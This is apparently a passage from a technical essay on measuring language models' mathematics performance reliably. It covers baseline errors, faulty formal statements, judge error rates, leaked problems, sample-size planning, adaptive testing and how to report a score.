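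A poor test setup distorts a measured gain most when it lowers only the baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read reinforcement-learning papers and found that most reported a much lower score for the untrained model than its developers or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested. One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for rewarding correct answers. Its untrained model started from about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. With the same final scores, the gains over that higher baseline would be about 6 and 14 points.

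That recalculation assumes that a better setup wouldn't also raise the trained model's score. It might, and the original gains could then be right. To find out, researchers need to test both models in the same way. Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their trained models and individual answers so that others can run this comparison.

A partial replication supports the conclusion about DeepScaleR. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) introduced OlymMATH, 200 olympiad problems taken from printed books and magazines to reduce the risk that models had seen them. With 64 answers per problem, DeepScaleR scored 22.3% on the 100 easier problems, compared with 16.0% for the distilled model it started from. On the 100 harder problems, it scored 4.1%, compared with 1.5%.

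The same results also suggest that a re-test sometimes found "no significant gain" because it was too small to detect one. Light-R1, a variant of the larger 7B distilled model, gained only 0.7 points on AIME 2024 and 2.0 on AIME 2025 in the re-test, but 5.5 points on the easier half of OlymMATH. The AIME 2024 gain had a run-to-run margin of about 5 points either way, so it is compatible with the OlymMATH gain. STILL-3 also beat its starting model by more than 2 points on each half of OlymMATH, but this is weaker evidence because the teams that built STILL-3 and OlymMATH overlap.

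### Faulty problems

A single faulty problem moves the score by 0.37 percentage points on a set of 272 problems and by 3.3 percentage points on a set of 30. A wrong answer key or an unprovable statement lowers the score of any model that would have solved a correct version of the problem, while a statement that is easier than intended raises scores.

Formal statements are prone to both kinds of error. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a careless translation can change a theorem's meaning without warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from ProofNet in which the formal version of a linear-algebra exercise leaves out the condition that the space is finite-dimensional.

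Ospanov and colleagues checked every statement in MiniF2F by hand. They found 16 that are unprovable as written, 13 of them in the test half, and changed more than 300 statements. Those 13 limit scores on the test half to 231 of 244, or 94.7%. Two of the results listed earlier are higher (95.9% and 99.6%), so those systems must have used a version with at least some repairs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least five widely used versions of MiniF2F and note that researchers often don't report which one they used.

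Impossible problems remove a fixed share of a model's correct answers, as wrong answer keys do in FrontierMath, so they lower scores more as models improve. With 13 of 244 problems impossible, a model with a true accuracy of 50% loses 2.7 percentage points and one with 95% loses 5.1.

The opposite fault mattered more in MiniF2F. The table gives scores on the original test half and on two corrected versions of it, with 32 attempts per problem. The "matched" version makes the formal and English statements agree. The "competition" version also restores the original contest task, so a model may have to find the answer before proving it.

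| Prover | Original | Matched | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every prover scored 5 to 10 points lower on the matched version, but their ranking stayed the same. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lost about 13 problems, and Ospanov and colleagues' breakdown accounts for nearly all of them. The prover solved 5 of the 13 repaired statements but lost 7 of 40 statements that had been somewhat too easy and 10 of 45 that had been much too easy, a net loss of 12. The breakdown explains less of the loss for Goedel-V2, which lost about 19 problems overall but only 2 net in these groups.

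The number of errors in MiniF2F depends on what counts as an error. *Discover and Prove* (2026) had two experts check each problem and repaired only about 15 mismatches in meaning. It treated statements that give away the answer separately, whereas Ospanov and colleagues corrected simplifications of every kind. A simplified statement is a fair test of whether a model can prove that formal statement, but it becomes an error when people read the score as the share of contest problems the model can solve.

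Corrected versions of a benchmark can still contain errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five benchmarks. In both of Ospanov and colleagues' versions, the checkers produced eight machine-verified findings of false or meaningless statements, including three counterexamples. Ospanov and colleagues report a formal proof of every theorem. A theorem can't have both a proof and a counterexample, so one of the teams made a mistake unless they used different copies of the files.

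*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the 371 statements (31.8%) in the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, and corrected them to produce ProofNet#. Many of these mistakes may leave a theorem about as hard as before, so ProofNet scores weren't necessarily wrong by 32 points. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the provers they tested scored lower after the repairs, so the mistakes had helped those provers on balance.

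They also repaired 20 unprovable statements from four datasets. Two small provers had solved none of these before the repairs; afterwards, one solved 3 and the other solved 2. So the faults had lowered these provers' scores only slightly, though they would have lowered a stronger prover's score more.

### Marking errors

When a language model marks the answers, it sometimes rejects right ones and accepts wrong ones. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A model with true accuracy p then gets an expected score of

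observed score = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Chernyshev and colleagues measured these rates for 20 judges. They collected solutions to 271 U-MATH problems from each of four models, then used algebra software and human experts to determine which of the 1,084 solutions were right. The best judge, o1, reached an F1 of 90.1%. With the standard prompt, no model without extended reasoning scored above 81.5%. F1 combines the share of solutions marked right that are right with the share of right solutions that the judge marks right. The scores here average that F1 with the equivalent one for wrong solutions.

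o1 accepted 91.4% of the right solutions and 11.4% of the wrong ones. If it marked a model that truly solves 30% of problems, the right answers would contribute 0.30 × 91.4 = 27.4 points and the wrong ones 0.70 × 11.4 = 8.0 points, for a score of 35.4%. The next table repeats this for three other judges.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Score if truth is 30% | If 60% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91.4% | 11.4% | 35% | 59% | 83% |
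| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.3% | 34% | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 11.9% | 26% | 40% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 76.6% | 52.1% | 59% | 67% | 74% |

Even o1, as a judge, scores weak models too high and strong models too low, and the two errors cancel at a true accuracy of 57%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepts more than half of all wrong solutions, so its scores barely separate weak models from strong ones.

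Anyone who knows the two rates can invert the formula:

p = (observed score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With o1 as judge, the correction changes an observed score of 50% to (50 − 11.4)/(91.4 − 11.4) = 48.3%. Dividing by 0.80 also widens the error bar. On 272 problems, the 95% margin grows from 5.9 points to 7.4, the same as for an uncorrected score on only 174 problems. The 91.4% and 11.4% rates are also estimates. If someone measured them on just 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, their uncertainty alone would add a standard error of almost 4 points.

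The rates must also be measured on solutions like the ones being marked. Chernyshev and colleagues used o3-mini to mark U-MATH itself. In their test of judges, o3-mini accepted 89.0% of right solutions and 9.8% of wrong ones, so by the formula no model could expect to score above 89.0%. Yet o1 scored 93.1% on the text problems, which the correction turns into an impossible 105%. This happened because they had deliberately picked problems with hard-to-mark solutions for the test of judges. o3-mini must make fewer mistakes on ordinary U-MATH problems, so correcting the scores it gives there with the published rates would make them less accurate.

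A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the solutions. As a judge, o1 had an F1 score of 94.4% on solutions by a Llama model and 86.1% on those by a Qwen model. If these figures were o1's accuracy on both right and wrong answers, two models that each solve 90% of problems would score 86% and 79%. Pairing the results problem by problem wouldn't reveal that this gap is false, because the marks themselves are biased.

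Chen and colleagues show how a judge can reject a right answer. The stored answer was a formula that used rounding up, and the model gave the same formula as two cases, for even and odd n. The judge, GPT-4o, derived that the two were equivalent but marked the answer wrong because its form differed.

Marking errors probably matter little for CHAMP, because each of the two marking steps was more than 97% accurate. If the two steps together marked 6% of correct answers wrong and 6% of wrong answers correct, adjusting for these errors would raise GPT-4 Turbo's score from 58.1% to 59.2%.

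Newer evidence comes from a related task, checking whether a translation of a problem into Lean keeps its meaning. Ospanov and colleagues gave a translation model called Herald 128 attempts at each statement in MiniF2F's test half. Its success rate was 97.5% according to an automated judge and 62.7% according to human experts. With a single attempt, the judge's figure was lower than the experts', at 49.6% against 55.3%.

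Selection also seems to explain the reversal. The experts examined only the first translation that Lean accepted as grammatical, while the judge apparently had all 128 to choose from. A judge that is adequate for single answers can be useless for best-of-many scores. If it wrongly approved only 3% of bad translations, independently each time, it would still approve at least one of 128 bad ones 98% of the time.

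Proof checkers also make mistakes, though far fewer than language models. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug that made older versions of Lean accept some incomplete proofs. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, including one in MiniF2F, where each problem is worth 0.4 points.

### Leaked problems

If a model remembers a share L of the answers from its training and would otherwise solve a share p of those problems, its score is too high by L(1 − p). For example, a weak model that would normally solve 10% of AIME problems gains 18 percentage points if it remembers 6 of the 30 answers.

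*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for leaks by giving models the first 60% of a problem's text and checking whether they completed the rest word for word.

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| OCWCourses | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
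| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH500 problems correctly when given only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could not have worked out most of those answers from an incomplete question, so its training data almost certainly included the problems. The difference between the two AIME exams, 6 problems against none, is weaker evidence on its own, but chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

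LIMR and Oat-Zero both started from this model. Leaked problems are a natural explanation for why both gained a lot on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025, since the training may have made the model better at recalling answers it had already seen. Leaks don't explain why both gained at least 17 points on OCWCourses, where the model could complete only one of the 272 problems. Better answer formatting might explain much of that gain, since Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model, which used neither method, scored 35.0%, about the same as LIMR and Oat-Zero.

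The test found almost no leaks in OCWCourses, but it can't rule out that a model has seen a problem; it can only detect some cases where it has. Contractors had added missing information to many of the problems, so a model could know the original MIT exercise and its answer and still fail to reproduce the edited wording.

Wu and colleagues attributed the puzzling gains from random rewards to leaked problems. In their own experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 but did little or nothing for Llama. They generated arithmetic expressions of 5 and 10 steps, which no model could have seen, and trained the same Qwen model on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse.

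The experiment is consistent with their explanation but doesn't rule out others, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty, and Wu and colleagues had to use a graded reward for it instead of the usual right-or-wrong one. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH500 came from the model adapting to a chat format that had lowered its initial score, which agrees with Chandak and colleagues' account. In *Mirage or Method?*, a conference paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflicting conclusions to how well a model and a task are matched.

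Leaks in one family of models don't imply that every high score comes from memorized answers. Sun and colleagues took the easier half of OlymMATH from printed sources and aimed for about the difficulty of AIME. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.2% on it and 92.0% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.6% and 79.8%. If these models had recalled many of their AIME answers, both should have done noticeably worse on the printed problems. This comparison assumes the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to establish. The small distilled model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, but only 16.0% on the printed problems.

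Fresh contests give the cleanest evidence, but each has few problems and may differ in difficulty from the last. A single model's drop from one exam to the next can easily be due to chance, as it could be for the small DeepSeek model. Comparing drops between models is more informative, because a harder exam should lower every model's score. LIMR scored 22.9 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while s1.1, tested in the same way, scored 2.0 points higher. A contest is fresh only for models whose training data predate it. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but a model trained in 2026 could have seen every problem with a full solution.

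## How many problems are enough, and what helps when there cannot be more?

The number of problems needed depends mostly on the smallest difference that matters. About 200 problems are enough to detect a true gap of 10 points between two typical models, but a gap of 3 points takes about 2,200 problems and a gap of 1 point nearly 20,000. Repeated runs, new versions of old problems and adaptive testing can all get more information from the available problems or answers, but none of them fully replaces a varied supply of new problems.

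### Planning a test set

To plan a test set, one makes the minimum detectable difference equal to the gap of interest and solves for the number of problems. This gives Miller's sample-size formula:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + W_A/R + W_B/R)/δ².

Here δ is the true gap that the comparison should detect with 80% probability, and 7.85 comes from squaring 2.80 before rounding it. As before, ω² is the problem-to-problem variance of the gap, W_A and W_B are the run-to-run variances, and R is the number of runs.

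In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, there is no run-to-run error and the gap is 3 points, so

n = 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03² ≈ 969.

Miller concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions. (The assumptions behind the example actually give an ω² of 1/12, and the answer would then be 727.) But models usually reason at length before answering a mathematics problem, and then it takes many runs to bring run-to-run error close to zero. The third column of the table adds a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model. The last column uses Wang's rule, under which the total variance is about 0.25 for two similar models that score around 50%.

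| True gap (points) | Miller's example, no run-to-run error | Miller's example, one run each | Typical models near 50%, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,721 | 34,884 | 19,623 |
| 3 | 969 | 3,876 | 2,181 |
| 5 | 349 | 1,396 | 785 |
| 10 | 88 | 349 | 197 |

With single runs of typical models, MATH and UGMathBench, with about 5,000 problems each, are large enough to detect a 3-point gap. The five small sets are too small to detect even a 5-point gap.

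Halving δ quadruples the number of problems needed. Raising power from 80% to 90% adds about a third, which increases Miller's 969 to 1,297. The researcher can choose δ and the power, but has to estimate the variances from data. The number of problems needed is proportional to the sum of the variances, so if the estimated sum is half the true value, the test set will be half as large as it should be.

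If each model will do only one run, the sum of the variances is the share of problems on which the models disagree, minus the square of the gap, so researchers only need to count disagreements in a pilot. Suppose two models disagree on 20 of 100 pilot problems. Detecting a gap of 3 points would then take about 1,740 problems. But the 95% Wilson interval for the disagreement rate runs from 13% to 29%, so the number needed could be anywhere from about 1,150 to 2,500.

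A pilot with several runs can also show how much repetition would help, but the obvious estimate of ω² is then too high, because a model's success rate over a few runs still contains some run-to-run error. With five runs per model, this error would add (1/6 + 1/6)/5 to the 1/9 in Miller's example and raise the planned number of problems from 969 to 1,550. Subtracting the estimated W_A/R + W_B/R corrects this. Wang tested such a correction on MATH500 with five answers per problem. Without it, estimates of the variance were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

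The choice of pilot models also matters, because the number of problems needed depends on how strongly the two models' chances of solving each problem are correlated. When two models each have V = 0.17 and enough runs to make run-to-run error negligible, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 300 problems if that correlation is 0.9 and about 1,500 if it is 0.5. A pilot for comparing two versions of one model should therefore not use unrelated models. If the problems come in groups, Miller advises drawing whole groups for the pilot, so that it captures the correlation within them.

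### More problems or more runs?

A fixed budget can pay for more problems or for more answers to each one. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best split. Suppose each problem costs c_p to write and check, and each answer costs c_g to generate and mark. A budget of B then pays for n = B/(c_p + R c_g) problems with R runs each. Putting this n into the variance of a score, (V + W/R)/n, gives

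(V + W/R)(c_p + R c_g)/B.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R. One, V c_g R, grows with R, and the other, W c_p/R, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs is

R* = √(W c_p/(V c_g)).

On the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, W was about 0.28 times V, so repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as another answer.

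Advanced mathematics problems can cost far more than that. Suppose an expert charges $500 to write and check a problem, and each answer from the model costs $0.50. With V = 0.17 and W = 0.08, the values used earlier for a model that scores 50%, R* is √(0.08 × 500/(0.17 × 0.50)), or about 22. The table shows what $50,000 would buy at these prices.

| Runs per problem | Problems | Standard error for similar problems (points) |
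|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 99 | 4.3 |
| 22 | 97 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 90 | 4.4 |

Five runs are nearly as good as 22. Zhou and colleagues also found that when the best number of runs was about 16, stopping at five made the interval only 1.3% wider.

R* depends on the purpose of the test. If the builders plan to test 20 models, each run requires 20 answers, which cost $10, and R* falls to about 5. For a comparison between two closely related models, the formula uses ω² in place of V and W_A + W_B in place of W, which gives an R* of nearly 50 at a correlation of 0.9. For someone who tests a model on an existing benchmark, the cost of the problems does not matter, so extra runs are worthwhile until W/R is small compared with V. Zhou and colleagues call R* illustrative because real costs vary between problems and models.

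### Larger collections and generated versions

Under the rule for typical models, single runs can detect a gap of about 4.2 points on U-MATH's 1,100 problems and about 2.0 points on UGMathBench's 5,062. Xu and colleagues could make UGMathBench so large because their university's online homework system already held the problems and answers.

Homework problems written for a web page are sometimes unusable as plain text. Xu and colleagues examined 100 problems that o1-mini had failed in at least one of three versions, and found that 19 of the 300 versions (6.3%) were unusable, for example because they relied on a variable from an earlier problem. No model can solve an unusable version, so all of them should be among the 43.7% of problems where o1-mini failed at least one version. This gives an estimate of about 2.7% for the whole collection. These faults would lower o1-mini's score of 68.0%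 by about 1.9 points, which is more than the 95% margin of error of 1.3 points for 5,062 problems. In a collection this large, finding the faulty problems helps more than adding new ones.

Programs can also enlarge a set by changing the numbers in its problems, but the gain has a limit. If a model's results on different versions of the same problem have a correlation of 0.6, roughly the middle of the range implied by o1-mini's results, even unlimited versions of 30 problems give only as much precision as 30/0.6 = 50 unrelated problems. New versions are still at least as useful as repeated runs of the originals, because they average out the effect of the particular numbers as well as the randomness between runs.

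That luck can be visible even on a large set. In Xu and colleagues' results, 21 of the 23 models scored higher on the second version of UGMathBench than on the first, typically by about one point. The second set of numbers was apparently slightly easier, so testing two models on different versions could create a false gap between their scores.

Generated versions are more useful against leaks. Xu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on data that included part of one version of the test. As the share of leaked problems rose from 5% to 20%, the gap between the model's average accuracy and the share of problems it solved in all versions grew from 3.4 to 4.6 points. The increase is small, but in the direction one would expect if the model had memorized particular numbers.

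### Choosing the most informative problems

Many problems in a large set reveal little about a given model, because it is almost certain to solve them or almost certain to fail. Item response theory, a branch of exam statistics, puts this into numbers. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives its simplest model, in which the probability that a model solves a problem is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

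Here θ is the model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, P is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply P rises with ability. In this simplest version, it is the same for every problem. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) lets it vary between problems, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also allows for lucky guesses.

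If a model cannot solve a problem by guessing, the problem gives a²P(1 − P) of information about the model's ability, where P is the probability that the model solves it and a measures how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1, a problem whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives 0.25. If the problem is four units too easy, P is 98% and the information is only 0.018, so it takes about 14 such problems to replace one well-matched problem. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

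An adaptive test uses this to choose problems one at a time. Researchers first estimate every problem's difficulty and discrimination from many earlier models' results. The test starts with a problem of medium difficulty, updates the new model's estimated ability after each answer, and then picks the most informative problem left. It ends after a fixed number of problems or when the standard error is small enough.

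The share of correct answers on such a test is not a benchmark score because, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) explains, the selected questions are informative rather than representative. Strong models get harder problems, so their raw scores also tend towards 50%. To recover an ordinary score, researchers predict the model's results on the problems it was not given from its estimated ability.

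Li and colleagues calibrated their method on more than 3,000 models and tested it on five benchmarks, including one in mathematics, GSM8K. On GSM8K and the science benchmark ARC, it needed as few as 30 to 36 problems. Its predictions of full-benchmark scores were typically off by about 5 points or less.

Li and colleagues report using up to 90% fewer problems than the whole benchmark, but the reduction is smaller when compared with a random sample. On HellaSwag, 41 adaptively chosen problems predicted the full score with an average error of 2.0 points, against 2.4 for 100 random ones. On TruthfulQA, the average error was 2.3 points with 48 adaptively chosen problems and 2.1 with 100 random ones. Adaptive selection therefore reduced the number of problems by between a half and two thirds compared with random sampling, for about the same accuracy.

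Simpler selection methods also do little better than random sampling. *CoT-Core* (2026) reports that a random 5% of GSM8K, or about 66 problems, predicted the full score with an average error of 2.9 points. Grouping similar problems and sampling from the groups reduced the error only to 2.8 points.

Researchers disagree about whether item response theory makes language-model scores more stable. Madaan and colleagues called it a "false promise" because methods based on it increased the variation in scores. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for methods that give every model the same selected problems, but found that adaptive tests reduced the variation. They followed six models through training on six benchmarks, including GSM8K. The ups and downs of a model's score added up to about 29 times its net change over training with 10 random problems per benchmark, and about 11 times with 10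 adaptively chosen problems. On MMLU, adaptive selection also avoided nearly all the questions with known errors in the answer key.

Wang remains doubtful, because no method can get a reliable signal from a few questions if a model's answers to them vary a lot between runs. Hofmann and colleagues' results show that good selection can reduce this problem. However, only one of their six benchmarks, GSM8K, is devoted to mathematics, and it consists of grade-school word problems. Running reasoning models on olympiad problems at a high sampling temperature would be a harder test.

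Adaptive testing faces more basic obstacles in advanced mathematics. It needs a large bank of problems and results from many models on each one. A 30-problem contest leaves almost nothing to choose from, and a new benchmark has no earlier results. Even a perfect adaptive test only reproduces a model's score on the full bank, including that score's problem-sampling error.

The method is also weakest for the best models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every problem no calibration model solved gets the same maximum difficulty, so these problems can't distinguish between models stronger than the calibration models. Li and colleagues tested a related weakness on ARC by calibrating on models released before May 2024 and testing later ones. The average error in predicted scores rose from about 3.3 points to 4.4.

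*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, adds that adaptive tests give models different problems, which makes direct comparison harder. Researchers then lose most of the benefit of pairing. Li and colleagues also warn that a shortened test may concentrate on narrow skills unless its designers control the mix of topics.

### Harder problems

Wang argues that a very small set of very hard problems is likely to produce little information, although some people consider such a set acceptable if the problems are too hard to guess. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a success gives 6.6 bits of information and a failure gives 0.01, but successes are so rare that the average is 0.08 bits. Thirty such problems give about 2.4 bits in total, whereas thirty problems that the model has an even chance of solving give 30 bits.

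To show why the usual error bars apply once models start to solve such problems, Wang imagines mixing two models by taking each answer from one or the other at random. The mixture's score varies by luck, as it would if a model were guessing on a multiple-choice test, even though neither model is guessing.

Interviewers learn a lot from a few hard problems. Wang says this is because they pay attention to how a candidate solved the problem and whether the solution seemed memorized. Most benchmarks score a long solution only as right or wrong, and Wang argues that smaller, harder sets would need to get more information from each question.

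Partial credit is one way to reduce the standard error without adding problems. If marks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for all-or-nothing marks that also average 50%. On 30 problems, the standard error would fall from 9.1 points to 5.3. But someone then has to grade the working reliably, and the score no longer shows the share of problems that the model solved.

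### Combining benchmarks

Developers often average a model's scores on several benchmarks. Take five sets with 30, 40, 272, 500 and 675 problems. (The first four are the sizes of AIME, AMC 2023, OCWCourses and MATH500.) If the model scores 50% on each, the variance of the equally weighted average is

(0.25/30 + 0.25/40 + 0.25/272 + 0.25/500 + 0.25/675)/5²,

which gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The two smallest sets contribute 89% of the variance, so the average is less precise than the score on the 500-problem set alone, which has a standard error of 2.2 points.

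Pooling all 1,517 problems and counting each one equally reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, but the score then mostly reflects the two largest sets, which have 77% of the weight, while the 30-problem set has 2%. A model that scores 20%, 20%, 30%, 80% and 40% on the five sets averages 38% if each set counts equally, and its pooled score is about 50%. Both scores are valid, but a developer who chooses between them after seeing the results can report the higher one.

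To compare two models across benchmarks, Wang suggests combining z-scores. The z-score for one benchmark is the gap divided by its standard error. With a weight w for each benchmark, the combined value is

z = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)/√(w₁² + w₂² + …).

Suppose one model leads on all five sets, with z-scores of 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.3. None of these gaps is significant on its own, but with equal weights the combined z is 5.8/√5 = 2.6, and the p-value is about 0.01. Weighting each benchmark by √n, which Wang describes as counting every problem equally, gives a combined z of 2.4. Wang recommends equal weights as a starting point, since different benchmarks may test different abilities.

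The combined z-score is good evidence that one model is better overall, but it doesn't measure how much better. It also relies on the assumptions that the benchmarks are independent and that nobody chose them for their results. The first assumption is false for MATH and MiniF2F, for example.

### The case for a small set

A graduate course at Harvard produced the 211 applied-mathematics problems that Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *HARDMath2*. Each week, students had to write at least one problem that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't solve. They supplied a numerical check of their own solution, and other students reviewed it. In the final oral exam, each student answered questions about a problem they had submitted. The older HARDMath is seven times as large but much less varied. For a conclusion about applied mathematics in general, the students' problems could well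 be worth more. (They are a poor basis for comparing Gemini with other models, however, since the students kept problems that Gemini had failed.)

A small set of carefully checked problems can measure accuracy better than a much larger set that includes impossible ones. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, a set of 200 flawless problems has a standard error of 3.5 points. A set of 5,000 problems has the same total error if about 7% of them are impossible. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the two sets have equal error when 2.3% of the larger set is impossible, which is slightly less than the estimated share of unusable problems in UGMathBench.

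Faulty problems do less harm when comparing models. If 5% of the problems are impossible for both models, a true gap of 5 points shrinks only to 4.75. A large, imperfect set is therefore often better for ranking models, and a small, clean one for measuring how often a strong model fails.

Small sets are also adequate when the gap between models is large. The rule for typical models scoring near 50% implies that about 50 problems are enough to detect a gap of 20 points. Chernyshev and colleagues found a gap of 66 points between o1 and Ministral 8B on the text problems in U-MATH. If o1 can solve every text problem that Ministral can, a random dozen of the U-MATH text problems would show a significant difference more than 90% of the time.

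### How to report one score

Readers can check for most of the errors described so far if the developer publishes a few facts with the score, including the wording of the prompt. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) reworded the prompts of three benchmarks, none devoted to mathematics, without changing their meaning. The scores of five leading models varied so much that a developer could often pick a wording to suggest a particular ranking. Lior and colleagues recommend averaging over several wordings and using a cheaper model to estimate how many are enough.

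The example below reports an invented result for model A. It follows Miller's advice to give the number of problems and, for the comparison with another model, the standard error and the correlation. Its intervals treat the problems as independent. If a developer groups parts of the same exercise, the report should also give the number of groups.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Test set | OCWCourses, all 272 problems |
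| Runs | 4 per problem at temperature 0.7, with one prompt (text attached); run-to-run variance W = 0.05 |
| Score | 60.3% (656 of 1,088 answers correct) |
| 95% interval for similar problems from the same nine courses | 55.0% to 65.6% |
| 95% interval for these 272 problems | 59.0% to 61.6% |
| Topics (number of problems) | Solid-state chemistry 54% (97), astronomy 62% (53), differential equations 73% (48), dynamics and control 51% (26), microeconomics 71% (18), four other courses 58% (30) |
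| Paired comparison | Model B scored 55.1% on the same problems with 4 runs. A leads by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 1.7 and a 95% interval of 1.8 to 8.6. The correlation between the models' average marks is 0.80. |
| Marking | A program compared the answers using SymPy. A person checked 50 rejected answers and found 3 correct, so the score is probably about 2 points too low. |
| Versions tried | 3 versions of A. The developer chose one on a separate set of 200 problems and ran only that version on OCWCourses. |
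| Data | Every mark, by problem and run, in an attached file |
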